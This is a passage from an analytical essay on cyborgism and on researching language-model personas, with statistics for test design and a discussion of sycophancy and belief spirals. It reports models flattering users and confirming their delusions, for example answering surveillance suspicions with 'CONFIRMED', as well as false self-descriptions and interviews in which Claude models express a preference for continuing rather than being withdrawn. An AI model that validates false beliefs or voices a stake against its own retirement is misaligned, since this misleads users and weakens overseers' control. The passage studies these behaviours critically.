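The more important part of the objection is that trained characters may not be ordinary roles. In a later review of his own post, Kulveit wrote that they had turned out to be deeper. He compared them to a person's usual self, which can imagine being many other people but has a privileged position and can steer the underlying thinking. If he is right, the Assistant's preferences should show up even in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

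Marks and colleagues tested something close to this in the persona selection post. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would work out a probability with dice, a task it prefers, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference appeared across 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides swapped. The base model gave each side about 50 percent.

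A neutral simulator should have kept the coin fair, so the result counts against treating a chat model as a pure predictor. It favours Kulveit's view, but not decisively. The paper suggests that the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other characters, which persona selection could allow. The leak also has limits. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would.

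### How mode collapse got the wrong cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had the words "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus corrected this error within weeks in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus could no longer remember how the assumption had become a certainty. Over several months, Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people, some of them presumably well informed, and took the assumption as confirmed because none of them objected. Many others had made the same assumption. OpenAI had published a note saying that it used a "similar but slightly different" method, but Janus found it only on the day of the correction.

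The mistaken explanation was attractive because it had a plausible mechanism. Training a model to predict text rewards it for spreading its probability realistically across possible continuations, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding an answer that scores well and repeating it. A narrow range of answers therefore looked like a sign of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI then published a description of the actual method, which it called FeedME. It had trained the model to imitate answers written by people, together with model-written answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7. Selection of this kind can also narrow a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a cautious answer 40 percent of the time, a blunt one 40 percent and a joke 20 percent. Raters give top marks to half of the cautious answers, 5 percent of the blunt ones and 1 percent of the jokes. The cautious share of the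 selected answers is then

0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.01) = 0.200 / 0.222,

or about 90 percent. If a model learns these proportions and the raters select from its answers in the same way, the share rises to 99 percent. Two rounds of imitation are enough to produce the kind of certainty Janus observed, at least with these invented numbers.

The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. A commenter on the update had learned from Jan Leike of OpenAI that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied their behavior. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model, and some cases in which RLHF models had more varied output than base models. Settling the question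 would require training several models by different methods on known data.

Outsiders have also guessed a model's training correctly. In the LessWrong thread *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a commenter suggested that Sydney was not an RLHF model but a version of GPT-4 that its developers had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, and that text from web searches made it even less predictable. The commenter later added that others had confirmed the absence of RLHF. So a hostile chatbot and a monotonous one both turned out to lack the training that people blamed for their behaviour. Several training histories could have explained the behaviour, which is a good reason to record what a model did separately from why it might have done it. Janus's observations did not have to change after the correction, because readers could simply replace the name of the training method.

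### Running a test

An operator can't retrain a commercial model, but she can test what triggers a mode. Suppose she wants to know whether questions about the model itself lead to mystical language, as the Assistant Axis study would suggest. She starts half of her conversations with "How do language models choose the next word?" and the other half with "How do you choose the next word?" She keeps everything else the same, including the nine follow-up messages.

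She uses a date-stamped version of the model through the API, because a company can change the model behind its website without notice. She records the version, the system prompt, the temperature, the length limit and whether reasoning is on. Before collecting any replies, she writes down her prediction, how many conversations she will run and a rule for what counts. For example, a conversation might count if its last reply describes the model as part of a universal consciousness. Without a written rule, she could easily start counting any reply that mentions wonder.

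Each conversation has to start afresh and counts as one case, even if it contains ten mystical replies, because each reply influences the next. A colleague then applies the rule to the last reply from each conversation, in random order and without seeing the opening questions. The wording may still reveal the opening question, so the colleague also guesses which group each reply belongs to. If the guesses are much better than chance, the coding was not really blind, and the test needs a stricter rule or a second coder who doesn't know the hypothesis.

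Suppose the colleague finds mystical language in 3 of 20 conversations with "you" and in 0 of 20 with "language models". This looks like a discovery. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, measures how easily chance could produce such a split. If the wording made no difference, the three cases would fall at random among the 40 conversations, and the probability that all three would be in the first group is

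(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) ≈ 0.115.

They could equally have all been in the second group, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23).

The rates are just as uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3 to 38 percent for 3 of 20, and 0 to 17 percent for 0 of 20. With 20 conversations per group and no cases in the second, she would need at least 5 cases in the first to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rate in the first group were 15 percent, she would reach 5 only about one time in six, so failing to find the effect would be very weak evidence against it.

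If she runs 100 conversations per group and gets 15 and 0, the observed rates are the same as in the smaller sample, but p falls to about 0.00003. The range for the first rate narrows to between 9 and 24 percent. Larger effects take fewer trials to detect. When the message was three hyphens, Claude Opus 5 wrote documents in 9 of 12 replies with reasoning off and in 1 of 12 with it on, which gives a p-value of about 0.003.

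| Result | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 of 20 against 0 of 20 | 0.23 |
| 5 of 20 against 0 of 20 | 0.047 |
| 9 of 12 against 1 of 12 | 0.003 |
| 15 of 100 against 0 of 100 | 0.00003 |

These p-values apply only if the operator planned the comparison. If she tries twenty rewordings that have no effect, there is up to a 64 percent chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05. She can explore freely and then test the most promising wording on new conversations. In either case she should report every group she ran, with the number of conversations in each and any she left out, because a striking transcript is weaker evidence if it came from 500 attempts than if it came from 5.

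Even a clear result would only show that the wording matters for this version of the model. Talking about itself might have moved the model away from the Assistant, or the word "you" might have triggered the mystical language by reflex. She could tell these apart by testing "How do you spell 'necessary'?" with the same follow-up messages. If the mystical language is just as common, the word is the more likely cause.

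### Asking the model about its own state

Asking a model why it behaved as it did gives only weak evidence, because the model generates descriptions of itself in the same way as any other text, and they can be plainly false. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In another case, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The model was completing the phrase with a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any such goal.

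Post-training may also shape this kind of answer directly. Researchers have found a few internal patterns only in post-trained models, and some of these become active when the model is asked about its emotions. A calm denial or thoughtful expression of uncertainty may therefore reflect what developers rewarded.

If a model agrees that it has been giving scripted answers, that means little if it agrees just as readily in ordinary conversations, so an operator should ask there too. Its explanation may still be worth testing. For example, if it mentions a phrase in her prompt that she had overlooked, she can remove the phrase and count the scripted answers again.

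Asking a model about its mode can also change the mode. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, pressing a model to reflect on its own processes was one of the things that moved it away from the Assistant. An operator who still wants to ask should do so in a copy of the conversation, so that the question and answer don't affect the original.

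## Recording, sharing and withholding what is learned

Cyborgists have scattered what they know about particular models across a wiki, forum posts, chat servers and social media. These records include names for the models' modes and transcripts of conversations that few laboratories would have set up, but rarely counts of how often a behaviour occurs. Some of the tools never became public, because tools that help alignment researchers may also help people who are making AI more capable.

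### The wiki, the tag, the servers and the archive

The Cyborgism Wiki lists modes and hypotheses about them, and has entries on people. An archived entry, *Janus*, shows the wiki's style. It states that Janus first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, but also calls Janus a "two-faced hyperobject interning as a human being". A mock profile below this, drawn in text characters, lists the 2023 mentorship at MATS alongside a status of "quasi-fictional". The profile looks like a chat model wrote it, but no label distinguishes generated text from human writing.

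The entry is still useful in places, such as where it corrects the claim that Janus coined "the Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model towards good behaviour can make the opposite easier to bring out. But it lists no author, reviewer or editing rules, so it is better evidence of how the community talks than of how a model behaves.

LessWrong's tag page, also called *Cyborgism*, is a stub with no description. Registered users can write one, and they vote on how relevant each post is to the tag. The original post has a relevance score of 7, Demski's essay has 3 and Pantheon has 2. A post on whole brain emulation, which has little to do with steering a language model, is among those with a score of 1. Nobody reviews the posts before they appear, but readers can object in the comments. For example, Janus posted a correction about text-davinci-002 in the same place as the error.

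Discussion on Discord servers is faster but harder to check, because members can edit or delete their messages and search engines don't index them. Anima Labs, a non-profit institute that Janus and Antra Tessera founded in San Francisco in 2025, does much of its observation on Discord, where people and several models share a conversation. It also publishes *Still Alive*, an archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of being withdrawn from service. The institute reports that all current Claude models express a preference for continuing, even with interviewers of very different attitudes. An open archive of this size is much better evidence than a few chosen posts, though only of what the models write about withdrawal. Anima Labs also campaigns to keep old models running, so an outsider should repeat the classification of the replies.

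Members of the institute explained their approach in a conversation recorded in November 2025 and published on LessWrong in April 2026. When asked for firmer evidence than models' descriptions of themselves, they pointed to two Anthropic papers and an independent researcher's post. They said the effects that interested them appeared only in very large models, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. The participants had agreed to publish whatever was publishable, so the published version is an edited selection.

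Gwern Branwen's website also has lists of links and stored copies of many of the pages, including the wiki's entry on Janus. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* collects press reports, forum threads, company statements and fiction about Microsoft's chatbot. It preserves material that might otherwise disappear, but it needs checking. One LessWrong thread appears three times, and the transcript of the journalist Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot is dated 2026 instead of 2023. The directory also lists a complaint about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney" under 2022, before the public launch. That date matters for the history of the mode, but given the error in the transcript's date, a historian would have to check it against the complaint itself.

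### Where the imagery comes from

Many of the circulating transcripts are full of gods, awakenings and cosmic machinery. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the sources of this imagery in two conversations that Murray Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London, had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first was 43,000 words long and mainly about consciousness, and the second was 14,000 words long and about the end of the world and spiritual rebirth. Beth Singler, who does fieldwork among religious and transhumanist groups, read them as an ethnographer reads an interview with a believer, setting aside whether the claims were true.

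They found terms from ten religious and magical traditions, including Gnosticism, Theosophy and the New Age movement, but none specific to Islam. "Mindfire" goes back at least to a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, though it sounds like a new coinage. "The desert of the real" comes from the philosopher Jean Baudrillard and was popularized by *The Matrix*. A Buddhist mantra and a chant by the occultist Aleister Crowley came out slightly garbled. In one passage, Claude imagined guiding humanity to enlightenment. Shanahan had published a similar vision in a 2012 paper, which may well have been in the training data.

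The study also shows how much of the conversations came from the prompts. Shanahan introduced the future Buddha, the word "mindfire" and an imaginary cup of tea, which Claude then sipped. In the first conversation, Claude's replies contained a whisper only if his message did. When the replies were tentative, he asked for something more adventurous. The transcripts therefore show what an operator could lead this model to write, but are little evidence of what it would have written without him. Shanahan and Singler acknowledge that the prompts were improvised and that only a systematic study could establish what each contributed.

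They also describe where the prompts came from. The first conversation began with a prompt Mikhail Samin had posted on LessWrong. It told the model that nobody would see its answer if it whispered. The second adapted a prompt by Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, an AI company, in which the model acts as the command line of a computer that can create worlds. Both prompts circulated among people interested in "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can help bring about what it describes. The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group active at Warwick University from about 1993 to 2003.

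In April 2024, Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group Pause AI US, asked publicly what Janus was doing with Claude. Some users called it exploration, another called it entertainment, and one dismissed it as a bid for attention. Shanahan answered that it was behavioural study, philosophy, performance art and fun all at once, and Janus agreed. This makes the transcripts awkward as evidence, because a selection made as art may leave out the dull replies that a scientist would have to report.

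### What a usable record contains

Part of Elmore's complaint was that Janus took too long to say, in a thread full of mystification, that the replies were Claude's own, without edits or enhancements. One line in a record would have supplied that fact.

A usable record gives:

- the model version, settings and system prompt, as in any planned test, plus the date and the interface
- the full transcript, with the person's edits marked and the discarded branches included
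- the number of attempts
- the name or pseudonym of whoever chose the excerpt, and the reason for the choice

Loom already saves the discarded branches, so its users can supply the most laborious item by exporting a file.

Shanahan and Singler come close to this standard. They give the dates and interfaces and link to both transcripts. They report that Shanahan supplied seven words to finish two incomplete replies and inserted one imaginary file into a reply. They don't give the temperature or the number of other conversations he had.

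This mock entry shows why details matter. An operator asks a chat model for a poem about a harbour, and the poem ends, "Please don't close this window." She posts a screenshot with the caption "It's afraid". A colleague asks for the rest of the conversation and tests it.

| | Screenshot | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "The new model" | Full version name, through the API |
| Date | Day of posting | 14 and 15 September 2026 |
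| Settings | Missing | Temperature 1, reasoning off, limit of 800 tokens |
| System prompt | Missing | Empty |
| Earlier turns | Cropped out | Ten messages about a film in which people switch off an AI |
| Discarded replies | Missing | Four ordinary poems about harbours |
| Attempts | Missing | 60 conversations with the film messages, 60 without |
| Result | One plea | 21 pleas with the film messages, 1 without |
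| Selection | The operator liked the last line | The colleague counted every poem by a written rule |

The record supports the claim that this version of the model often ends a poem with a plea after a conversation about such a film, and rarely does so otherwise. That claim is narrower than what the screenshot suggests, which is that the model fears closure. Another researcher can repeat the test, and could find out whether the film matters or whether any talk of endings has the same effect.

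### Selection, retirement and private words

Even when every poster is honest, their posts together can mislead readers about how common a reply is. Suppose a certain reply occurs once in 1,000 conversations and 2,000 people each try the prompt once. The chance that at least one of them gets the reply is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. Whoever gets it will probably post it, and the others will have nothing notable to post. Readers then see a vivid example and none of the attempts that didn't produce it. A poster can avoid this by deciding beforehand to publish the first ten replies in order, whatever they contain.

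A complete record is less useful when nobody can run the model again. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others by request through the API. Outsiders can therefore still send the openings of Shanahan's two conversations to the same model and count the results, which is unusual for early records. Anthropic made no such promise for its other models. It keeps their weights, the numbers that define a trained network, but says that the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. It acknowledges that retiring models limits research. Anthropic also plans to preserve transcripts of interviews with models before they retire, and has run a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6. These interviews are useful as history,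 but researchers can't use them to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time.

Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that companies should avoid withdrawing models at all, because withdrawal is at least partly irreversible and much about the models is uncertain. Their argument from research is easier to accept, since a later discovery often calls for a comparison with an older model. It doesn't depend on their more contested argument that withdrawal may harm the model itself. As a stopgap, Anima Labs runs a platform, Arc, where some deprecated models remain accessible. Researchers who expect to lose a model can also run a fixed set of prompts many times before it is withdrawn and save everything.

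Private vocabulary is another obstacle. The home page of Anima Labs displays "pattern density: 0.73" and "observer entanglement: increasing", without units or a method. These are probably decoration, but the same page describes research with real numbers, and a stranger has to guess which is which. Other terms there, such as "symmetry breaks" and "self-encoding", may refer to something people have repeatedly observed. A community needs short names for things it discusses every day, but without a rule for when a name applies, two people can agree that a model showed a symmetry break while having different events in mind. A writer can prevent this by giving an example of what the term covers, along with a near miss that it excludes.

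### Transcripts as training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which now includes many conversations with earlier models. A later model may therefore learn from published transcripts how an AI is supposed to behave, and repeat the behaviour they record. If so, an operator who sees the same mode in three successive models can't count these as three independent observations.

Some people hope to use this loop by publishing stories about benevolent AI, so that future models learn benevolent characters. Shanahan and Singler call this alignment through hyperstition and say that the mostly benign visions in their two conversations already support it. That is thin evidence, because Shanahan steered the conversations firmly. They also report a worry that training data containing only kind machines might produce a less capable model, or one that flips more easily into its opposite.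 This may be why some members of the community deliberately post fragments in a malevolent voice.

Berglund and colleagues' Pangolin experiment is better evidence that the mechanism can work, because a model learned a behaviour from descriptions alone. But that training was concentrated on one statement, whereas a transcript on the web would be a tiny part of a model's training text.

A second case, from outside the laboratory, is Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that Andy Ayrey created by further training a model on material from conversations between pairs of Claude Opus instances. Some of those conversations combined prophecy with a crude internet joke, and the agent began promoting the joke as a prophecy on X. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency based on it, and the currency's market value passed 500 million dollars in little more than a week. The strange material did pass from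 one model's conversations into another model's output. But Ayrey had selected it for training, so the case shows the effect of concentrated exposure and doesn't show whether a commercial model would pick up such material from ordinary web data.

This doesn't explain all mystical output. Claude 3 Opus wrote its visions for Shanahan in the same month that Anthropic released it, so transcripts of its own conversations can't have been the cause. Centuries of religious writing and decades of science fiction are enough to explain them. Whether the transcripts strengthened the spiritual bliss state in later Claude models is an open question. A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, but remove all such transcripts and discussion of them from one model's data, and count how often each model reaches the state. Only a developer could do this at full scale, but others could try it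 with small open models.

Operators can check for simple copying more easily by searching the web for distinctive phrases from the reply. If a phrase turns up in an old transcript, the model may have learned it there. Finding nothing makes word-for-word repetition less likely, but the model may still have picked up the style. People who publish transcripts can put them in a compressed file or behind a request form, where automated collectors are less likely to read them. This makes the records slightly harder for researchers to reach, but it seems worthwhile for long collections of alarming text.

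### The dual-use objection

*Cyborgism* gives a different reason for holding back: the methods may speed up capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, as well as alignment research. Dupuis hoped that the two fields were different enough for some tools to favour alignment. Capabilities research has short feedback loops and advances largely by trial and error. Alignment research is more verbal and philosophical, and often has little contact with experiment, so a tool for developing verbal arguments might help it more. Dupuis did not rely on this, since most tools would probably serve both fields, and capabilities researchers who had made progress without much understanding might gain a lot from thinking more clearly.

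The post therefore proposes barriers of increasing strictness. Developers could avoid demonstrating new tools in public and avoid building tools that are useful straight out of the box. If this proved too weak, they could keep the code closed and control who gets access. If the risk still looked too great, they should be ready to abandon a direction or shut the project down. Dupuis admits that there is probably a strong inverse relationship between how well the softer barriers work and how much the methods speed up research. For example, a tool that takes months to learn will spread slowly among alignment researchers as well as through AI companies.

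As the post notes, voluntary restraint is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. When many groups can each release something harmful, the group that most underestimates the harm effectively decides for all of them. Suppose ten groups hold the same harmful tool, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

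In practice, the restrictions were partial from the start. When a reader of the post asked for a demonstration of Loom, someone replied with a link to a video and a playlist. The same person said that the public version was old and hard to use, that newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible, and that anyone interested could send a private message.

### Whether secrecy still matters

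Hiding the interface would achieve little now that several successors to Loom are public. AI companies use language models widely in their own research and programming and have their base models in-house, so a team that wanted a branching interface could build one faster than it could obtain someone else's secret version.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the companies mostly use chat models and agents, which doesn't mean that anyone there steers a base model paragraph by paragraph. If the method gave a large advantage that the companies had overlooked, good evidence of it could still be worth hiding. But the post described the evidence for the method as largely anecdotal, and secrecy prevents the independent tests that could improve it. Until somebody measures a large benefit, the harm that closed tools are meant to prevent remains hypothetical, while the tools certainly hinder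 outside researchers.

The full records described above would also make it easier to train an agent on operators' choices, a temptation Dupuis had foreseen. Each time an operator chooses one of five continuations, the file stores one preferred text and four rejected ones, the kind of comparison developers use in RLHF. A session with 20 choices gives 80 comparisons, all made by someone unusually skilled at directing a line of thought. One published tree would make no noticeable difference to a company that already collects such judgements in bulk, but a library of thousands of expert sessions might, and its owners could reasonably limit access to researchers who agree not to train on it.

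The case for withholding is stronger for prompts that reliably get a current model to give dangerous instructions. Whoever finds one can send the prompt and the full record to the developer, then publish the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate, but not the prompt. Other researchers can't repeat the test until the developer has fixed the fault, but they know that the fault exists and how often it appeared.

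## Keeping control of one's own judgement

Cyborgism depends on the person doing all the steering, and it isn't obvious how she would notice if she had stopped. In a 2023 comment on *Cyborgism*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger called this the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg. Most of the evidence on what can go wrong comes from forum comments and collected anecdotes. The best quantitative evidence is a large study of chat transcripts, which covers the general public rather than alignment researchers.

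### Who steers

Krueger considered what could happen if someone became a cyborg without understanding what they were doing. The person could be in control, the machine part could be in control, or control could lie somewhere in between. He thought only the first outcome was likely to be aligned enough.

A model with no goals of its own can still steer an operator's thinking, because the operator can only choose among the continuations it generates. Suppose an argument could turn towards either of two conclusions, and 90 percent of the model's continuations lean towards the first. If the operator generates five at a time, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that all five lean that way and she never sees the alternative, even though she chooses freely among them. With 20 continuations the chance falls to 12 percent, but someone who doesn't know that a view is missing has little reason to generate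 20.

Another commenter rejected Krueger's "something in the middle" and expected "something else", a goal structure that neither the human nor the model had to begin with. For example, a researcher trying to explain one odd result might keep the most interesting continuation at each step. After a week she could have half of a grand theory of intelligence, though she never set out to build one and the model was only continuing text. Janus's account of the early sessions contains a mild version of this. Janus got far more out of the system than seemed to go in, and called the nature of the control "mysterious". Since Janus also lets the purpose of a session change, it is hard to tell whether a new direction is a discovery or drift.

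The same commenter was fairly hopeful about the problem because it develops gradually, people have long experience with technologies that influence thought, and humans' slow pace limits the damage as well as the benefit.

Dupuis replied to Krueger by asking whether cyborgs worried him more than other systems with a person in the loop. For Dupuis, the work was meant to find out how to keep the person fully in control, so answering Krueger's question was critical to its success. That is a fair defence of the research, especially when the alternative is delegating to agents. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the post's argument that cyborgs are safer than agents already depends on the human being the only one steering. Loom helps a little by showing the operator the options she rejected, but not those the model never generated.

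Another commenter thought the objection applied almost entirely to the individual, who might stop being herself, and hardly at all to the strategic question of whether AI stays safe. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic. They argue that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If the humans on those teams have lost touch with their own values, and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work can move away from human values while humans remain nominally in charge.

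The study also offers a definition that the 2023 thread lacked. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. On this definition, how much of the text she types herself doesn't determine whether she is in control. An observer can rarely see what someone really values, but an operator could get some evidence by working through the same question with two models that tend to respond differently. If her conclusion changes with the model while the facts she has checked stay the same, the model is partly shaping her judgement.

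### Immersion

A commenter in the same thread, Flipnash, gave a more personal warning after working much like a Loom user but tracking the branches with the version-control program git. Flipnash wrote that the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text disappeared after a while, much as a player stops noticing the controller and feels the game character as part of the self. An operator in that state can be hurt by what a generated character says, and characters "will say anything with non-zero probability". Flipnash eventually shelved the project.

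Flipnash also warned that it is easy to lose sleep, especially for someone who feels "the weight of the world", and that hallucinations brought on by the model on top of sleep deprivation were unpleasant. The third warning was that negative text can lead to more of it. If an operator types that a problem is hopeless, a natural continuation is a page of reasons why, which makes the next page bleaker. Flipnash advised steering towards solutions and leaving any branch that dwells on things nobody can fix, such as the heat death of the universe.

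Janus recognised that the barrier was missing and had designed interfaces to remove it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. In the original post, Janus describes generated questions and revelations that stayed in mind away from the machine and were increasingly about the machine itself. But Janus found that seeing many continuations at once weakened this effect, because it is harder to believe that somebody is there when a character declares her love on one branch and complains about the weather on the next, though passages that felt true still affected Janus.

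This protection is plausible, but the evidence for it is one person's experience. It probably works better against getting attached to a character than against believing a bad idea, because twenty branches that all develop the same theory can make the theory look well supported. It also helps less with chat models, because their answers to the same prompt hardly differ.

One commenter, who had only used AI Dungeon, had felt most completely themselves while their thoughts were intertwined with the AI's. That may well have been a good experience, but it doesn't show that the commenter was in control of their thinking, since a person whom the AI had gradually led to a view might feel the same.

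Janus advised that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should become cyborgs. Simulators can be addictive for people who want to escape the real world, so the operator needs goals outside the simulator. Janus wanted to rely on people who care more about solving alignment than about escapism, and thought most of them would stay useful, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun. The advice is sensible but gives no way to tell who is resilient. It is also in tension with Flipnash's warning, because the people who care most about alignment are the most likely to feel the weight of the world and to keep going at three in the morning.

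### Sycophancy

With chat models, the danger comes more from sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues describe how training can encourage it. The reward in RLHF usually comes from a preference model, which developers train to predict people's ratings. Most of these ratings reflect short-term preferences, so a reply that pleases someone now can score highly even if she would regret acting on it a month later.

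Justis Mills (2025), in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, explains why the flattery fits each user so well. Language models infer a great deal about a writer from small clues, and post-training teaches them to use those inferences to give that person what she wants. A model may talk as if it had awakened when someone asks leading questions about machine consciousness, or reply to someone who writes like a serious researcher as a great scientist's assistant would in a film about the discovery. Mills doubts that the model is trying to trick anyone, but regards that as an open empirical question. If Mills is right, an operator who watches for signs of deceit won't find any, because the model is only matching her tone.

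From experience, Mills warns researchers that a model calls any idea above three out of ten for coherence "good", and that its enthusiasm has nothing to do with the idea's quality. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help, because it then attacks good and bad ideas alike. Mills still recommends models for learning established facts, but says they stop being reliable when someone tries to do original work.

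That is probably too strong as a general rule. Mills was writing from experience with mid-2025 models and gives no counts, and mathematicians have since found models useful on some of their own problems. The warning, like Demski's complaints, applies best where nobody can check the answer quickly.

### Belief spirals

In a belief spiral, the user suggests something, the model confirms it, and the user builds the next suggestion on that confirmation. Mills takes most of the evidence from Reddit threads. One person writes that their partner believes he is building the first "truly recursive" AI and has become a superior human. Another says they know two people who are each convinced that they alone awakened their AI.

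The most relevant account for researchers is from someone who had a psychotic episode about a week after first using a chatbot. The episode lasted about a week and a half and ended in a mental health facility, and full recovery took months. They reported no personal or family history of mental illness. They had been working from the premise that the chatbot was conscious and exploring what followed, which is an ordinary thing for a researcher to do. They noticed only afterwards that their questions had been leading. This is a single anonymous report, but it is a reason not to rely on a good psychiatric history as the only safeguard.

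Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes chatbots adopting personas that talk of spirals and awakening, in language much like that of the bliss state. Users post messages on the personas' behalf, some of which are meant to reach the training data of future models. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it also causes the user tangible harm.

Lopez found her cases by reading Reddit. In the comments on her post, she reports recording 115 of them and finding many more that she hadn't yet recorded, and says she isn't very good or organised at collecting this kind of data. She had searched about half of the communities in one directory, plus some others. She guessed that the true number was somewhere from about 2,000 to tens of thousands. *Parasitic AI*, an article from the organisation CivAI, describes a similar search through hundreds or thousands of Reddit accounts to find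 out what AIs were manipulating people into doing.

This method can show that the pattern exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because it finds only people who post in places where the searcher already expects to find them. Even the rough total is little help in estimating risk. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, so 2,000 cases would be 2.5 per million of them and 20,000 would be 25 per million, though some of the people involved used other chatbots.

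Collected cases also can't show that the chatbot was the cause. Suppose one person in 5,000 would have a first manic or psychotic episode each year regardless of chatbots. Among 800 million users, that is 160,000 people, many of whom would talk to a chatbot during the episode. The chatbot might have started the episode, made it worse, or only affected what it was about. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were use of psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. These are also impressions, and nobody compared the people she found with similar users who were unaffected.

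One reader asked what the process was like for the humans, and suggested that people who believe they are helping a sentient being are misguided altruists rather than hosts to a parasite. Another wanted to see complete conversations to judge how much prompting preceded the strange messages. Lopez had left out most details of individual delusions, partly to protect people from hostile attention. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, said the parasite idea had so far been fairly descriptive and asked what it predicts.

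One commenter began studying AI personas and then, by their own account, fell into an altered state that lasted from April to late June. They reported high energy and creativity, grandiose delusions, little appetite, and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to their brain. They were also short of sleep because of work. They insisted it was not ordinary psychosis. Another commenter replied that it matched the textbook symptoms of mania and urged them to see a psychologist. Lopez also thought "mania" was closer than "psychosis" and wanted a psychiatrist's opinion. A clinical study that repeatedly interviewed heavy users and compared them with similar people who rarely use chatbots could settle more than this exchange did.

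### How often it happens in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues could estimate how often conversations risked distorting a user's judgement, which the forum posts could not show, because they started with 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe on how likely each was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

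| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user took an action at odds with their values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 5,000 |

These rates are per conversation and don't translate into rates per person. If every conversation carried an independent risk of 0.048 percent, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have a 38 percent chance of at least one distorted belief. But the cases probably cluster. The 720 conversations could involve 720 people or a few dozen, and the researchers couldn't tell because they examined each conversation in isolation.

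The true rate of distorted beliefs is probably higher than 0.048 percent, since most people never return to a conversation to say that it misled them. The ratings are rough, however. Over 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale two random ratings would be that close 62.5 percent of the time. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

The most common cause of distorted beliefs in these conversations was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare, and the false belief was usually one the user already held, so an operator who checks every citation would still miss most of the distortion. In the worst group, the model answered suspicions of surveillance with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Most conversations that distorted beliefs escalated,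 and the users rarely tested those beliefs against reality.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Only conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret, scored below average. A user's feeling that a session is going well is therefore no evidence that it is, and is also a poor guide to how productive the user has been.

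In the same sample, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had just come out, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause. They also checked whether an Anthropic preference model would discourage such replies. On 360 prompts written to invite them, choosing the replies the model scored highest didn't much change how often the problem occurred.

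The study's figures are hard to apply to alignment research. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent in software development. The rate for researchers debugging code is presumably close to the software figure, but the study has no obvious counterpart to a researcher who spends weeks developing a theory of machine minds with a language model. The harm she should expect most often is the model praising a mediocre theory, which might count as only "mild" on the study's scale and so be left out of both percentages.

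### Safeguards, in order of use

The precautions below are practical advice. Neither Mills nor Sharma and colleagues compared people who took them with people who didn't, so the support for each one is indirect.

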